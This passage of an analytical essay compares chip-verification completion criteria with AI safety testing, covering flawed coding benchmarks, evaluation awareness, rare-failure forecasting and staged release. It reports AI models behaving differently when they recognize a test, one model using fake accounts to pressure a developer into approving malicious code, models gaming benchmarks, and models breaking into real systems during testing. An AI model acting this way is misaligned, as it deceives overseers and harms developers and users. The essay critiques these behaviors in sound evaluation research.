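| The tests demand a specific implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
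| The tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included relevant material. For one of them, the model's written reasoning includes a parameter recalled from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or specific wording for some problems.

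OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers found this flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's automated review found it in 4.1%.

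The first audit looked only at problems that models often failed, so it was much better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. Chip engineers make the same mistake when they investigate coverage holes but accept hits without checking them.

For safety decisions, a test that is too strict can be more dangerous than one that is too lenient, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds.

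### A frozen design

A developer can freeze a trained model because it is a file of numbers that can be copied exactly, whereas a factory can't guarantee that its chips are identical. But customers use a larger system that includes instructions, tools and safety filters, and the developer can change any of these after the tests.

The blog post on the August report describes how Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Tests of the intended system would not have revealed that the system in use lacked part of its protection.

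The arguments built on the tests also change. METR (2026) reviewed both the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic was revising it. METR's November review of automated research appeared 113 days after July 15, the date that determined which models it covered. A chip team can rerun its regression overnight after a late change. AI developers can rerun their automated tests almost as easily, but they can't repeat months of expert review for every update.

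### Behavior in tests and in use

A packet FIFO works the same way whether a testbench or a real producer sends it packets. Language models can often recognize a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Berglund and colleagues, in which leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. It also gives these measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models:

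| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer that counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by almost 80%, even though the ability to identify tests had more than tripled. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few spontaneous mentions and treated them as only a lower bound.

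Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and several experiments suggest it can. The same paper reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs of test awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning or removing them.

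Even with full records, experts may not be able to tell whether a model did well because it knew it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK institute's test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or evaluation awareness. The test scores are the same either way, but an improvement from training should carry over to real use, while one from awareness may not.

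Teams can at least measure the problem with the tool from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how reliably a model recognizes tests and how recognizable each benchmark is. The tool includes examples from evaluations in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. A developer could use it to report a recognition rate beside every safety score.

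### What 10,000 clean trials allow

The zero-failure bound from soak testing applies to AI too. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that limit, 1.2 billion requests would produce about 360,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one expected failure over the same number of requests would take 3.6 billion trials without a failure.

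Evaluation awareness makes the bound weaker still. Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a randomly distributed share *a* of *n* trials. Only (1 − a)n trials then provide information about real use, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). For 10,000 clean trials:

| Share recognized | Informative trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed in 1.2 billion requests |
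|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 45.5% | 5,450 | 0.055% | 661,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 36 million |

The middle row uses the figure for Opus 4.6 only as an illustration. The institute asked the model after the interaction, which doesn't measure what influenced its behavior at the time. The true effect could be smaller, or larger if the most dangerous scenarios also look most like tests.

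### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail trial doesn't record how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce an unwanted behavior. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it during testing.

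They then look at how the largest elicitation probability grows as they add queries. The method uses extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. If p is the largest probability among n queries, −ln p should fall along a straight line when plotted against n with logarithmic scales on both axes. Here is an invented example:

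| Queries | −ln p | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 10,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 2,981 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

Running each of the 10,000 measured queries once would probably produce no failures, but the forecast is that 100 million queries would include one with about a one in seven chance of causing the behavior.

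Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict unwanted behaviors at up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 10,000 queries to 1.2 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 120,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because this takes only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot, but they point out that nobody can build a test set that large to check the forecast.

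The most important assumption is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The paper suggests taking queries from past use or a small beta test. This is reasonable for ordinary users asking ordinary questions, but much less so for a new kind of product or for attackers who change their methods, because old queries will not represent either well. Like Good-Turing estimates for a random test generator, the forecast covers only what the source of the queries can produce.

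The Alignment Research Center is trying to avoid sampling altogether. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure that a model acquires in training. The method would need a description of the inputs the model will receive, but no examples of the failure. This would be closer to formal verification than to simulation. For now it is a research goal, and developers cannot use it to test a model before release.

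### The case for a completion criterion

Chip engineers would recognize these gaps. Nobody proved the Pentium 4 or Earl Grey correct before tapeout. Their teams worked from imperfect specifications and incomplete coverage models, with checkers that sometimes turned out to be broken. Coverage was still useful because it showed engineers at Digital and Intel what their tests had never exercised. Requiring proof from AI developers before they can use a stopping rule would hold them to a standard that chipmakers don't meet.

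Even a badly incomplete criterion would also improve on current practice. Today, an outsider who reads that testing was sufficient has to work out what the developer tested, what it skipped and why. With a coverage model and waivers, the developer would list each gap and give a reason for it, which METR or anyone else could dispute. This would partly provide the structured, checkable claims that Cotra finds missing. It would also make omissions harder to hide, as HELM's grid did.

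The strongest argument is that an AI developer can respond to an escape within hours by adding a filter, changing an instruction or withdrawing the model, whereas a chipmaker would need a respin. The developer can also release a model in stages. Suppose it first serves 0.1% of the expected 1.2 billion requests, or 1.2 million, and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate falls to 2.5 in a million, which would allow at most about 3,000 failures in the full 1.2 billion requests instead of 360,000. These requests come from real users, so tests that look artificial are no longer a problem.

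Staged release would also supply the representative queries that forecasting needs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability during deployment, both to warn in real time how close a model is to an unwanted behavior and to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Each stage could then have its own completion criterion, which would have to justify only the next increase in use rather than show that the model is safe for everyone.

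OpenAI found that AI models can now inspect test tasks in detail that was too expensive until recently. The same models could also look for holes in a coverage model or review proposed waivers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The argument from cost is convincing for harms that developers can detect and reverse, such as a wrong refund. But Anthropic's report treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the release of dangerous knowledge, and a developer can't recall a model whose files the public has downloaded. Even for reversible harms, somebody has to notice the failure, and the bound for the staged release assumes that a checker examined all 1.2 million requests and would have recognized any failure.

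Staged release also starts too late for some risks. The Claude models broke into real systems while Anthropic was still testing them, and METR's pilot was about agents that companies run internally. For these risks, the first test run already counts as use, so a developer would need a criterion for starting the tests as well as for ending them.

The comparison with chips also makes AI checkers look better than they are. A chip team's reference model can expose a bug even in a situation that nobody predicted, but no such model exists for good behavior in a general-purpose assistant. If a randomly generated conversation reaches a dangerous situation that nobody listed, the test will pass unless the checker recognizes the danger.

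Developers can also train models to do well on a published list of tests, deliberately or not. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A closed coverage model could therefore become less informative each time a developer used it. Keeping some tests secret would help, but it would make the list harder for outsiders to check.

A criterion has little effect if the developer can ignore it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's policy dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable while the measurements are this poor, since a rigid rule could block a safe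 model because of a faulty test. But it also lets a developer under commercial pressure decide for itself what to do about an open gap. OpenTitan appears to have released a chip at V2S, which suggests that chip projects do this too, but with smaller risks to other people's safety.

On balance, the arguments support using a closure criterion for narrow products and for reporting what a developer has and hasn't tested. They don't yet support treating closure as permission to release a powerful general-purpose model, because its developer can truthfully say that a stated test plan is complete, but not that the plan covers enough.

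### What a defensible criterion would contain

A defensible criterion would have to replace or repair each condition that AI lacks. Researchers already have an equivalent of mutation testing, in which they train models called model organisms to have known hidden objectives or behaviors, then see whether auditors can find them. As with faults inserted in RTL, a method that finds the planted problems may still miss natural ones.

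| Item | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The exact model, tools and safeguards that the results apply to | Partly: Anthropic's reports specify the models and dates they cover |
| An agreed list of behaviors and situations, with a rule for counting each as tested | No shared list: developers choose their own threats and benchmarks |
| A reviewed reason for every gap | Partly: Anthropic publishes the limitations of its argument |
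| Checkers tested on known faults | Partly: OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks, and researchers use model organisms |
| A recognition rate for each test | A tool exists, from Li and colleagues |
| A bound or forecast for the failure rate, with its assumptions | Methods exist, but forecasts for billions of requests remain unchecked |
| Outside reviewers who can see the evidence and publish it | Partly: METR has had extensive access, with heavy redactions |
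| A staged release plan with conditions for stopping | Partly: developers have thresholds, but can change their own rules |

The online shop's team could now meet nearly all of these conditions for its customer-service agent, because it controls the tools, can check its own records and handles a limited set of requests. For a general-purpose model, the agreed list is the condition furthest from being met. Stopping criteria that a developer can't later relax are also missing, but creating them depends more on company decisions or law than on new research.
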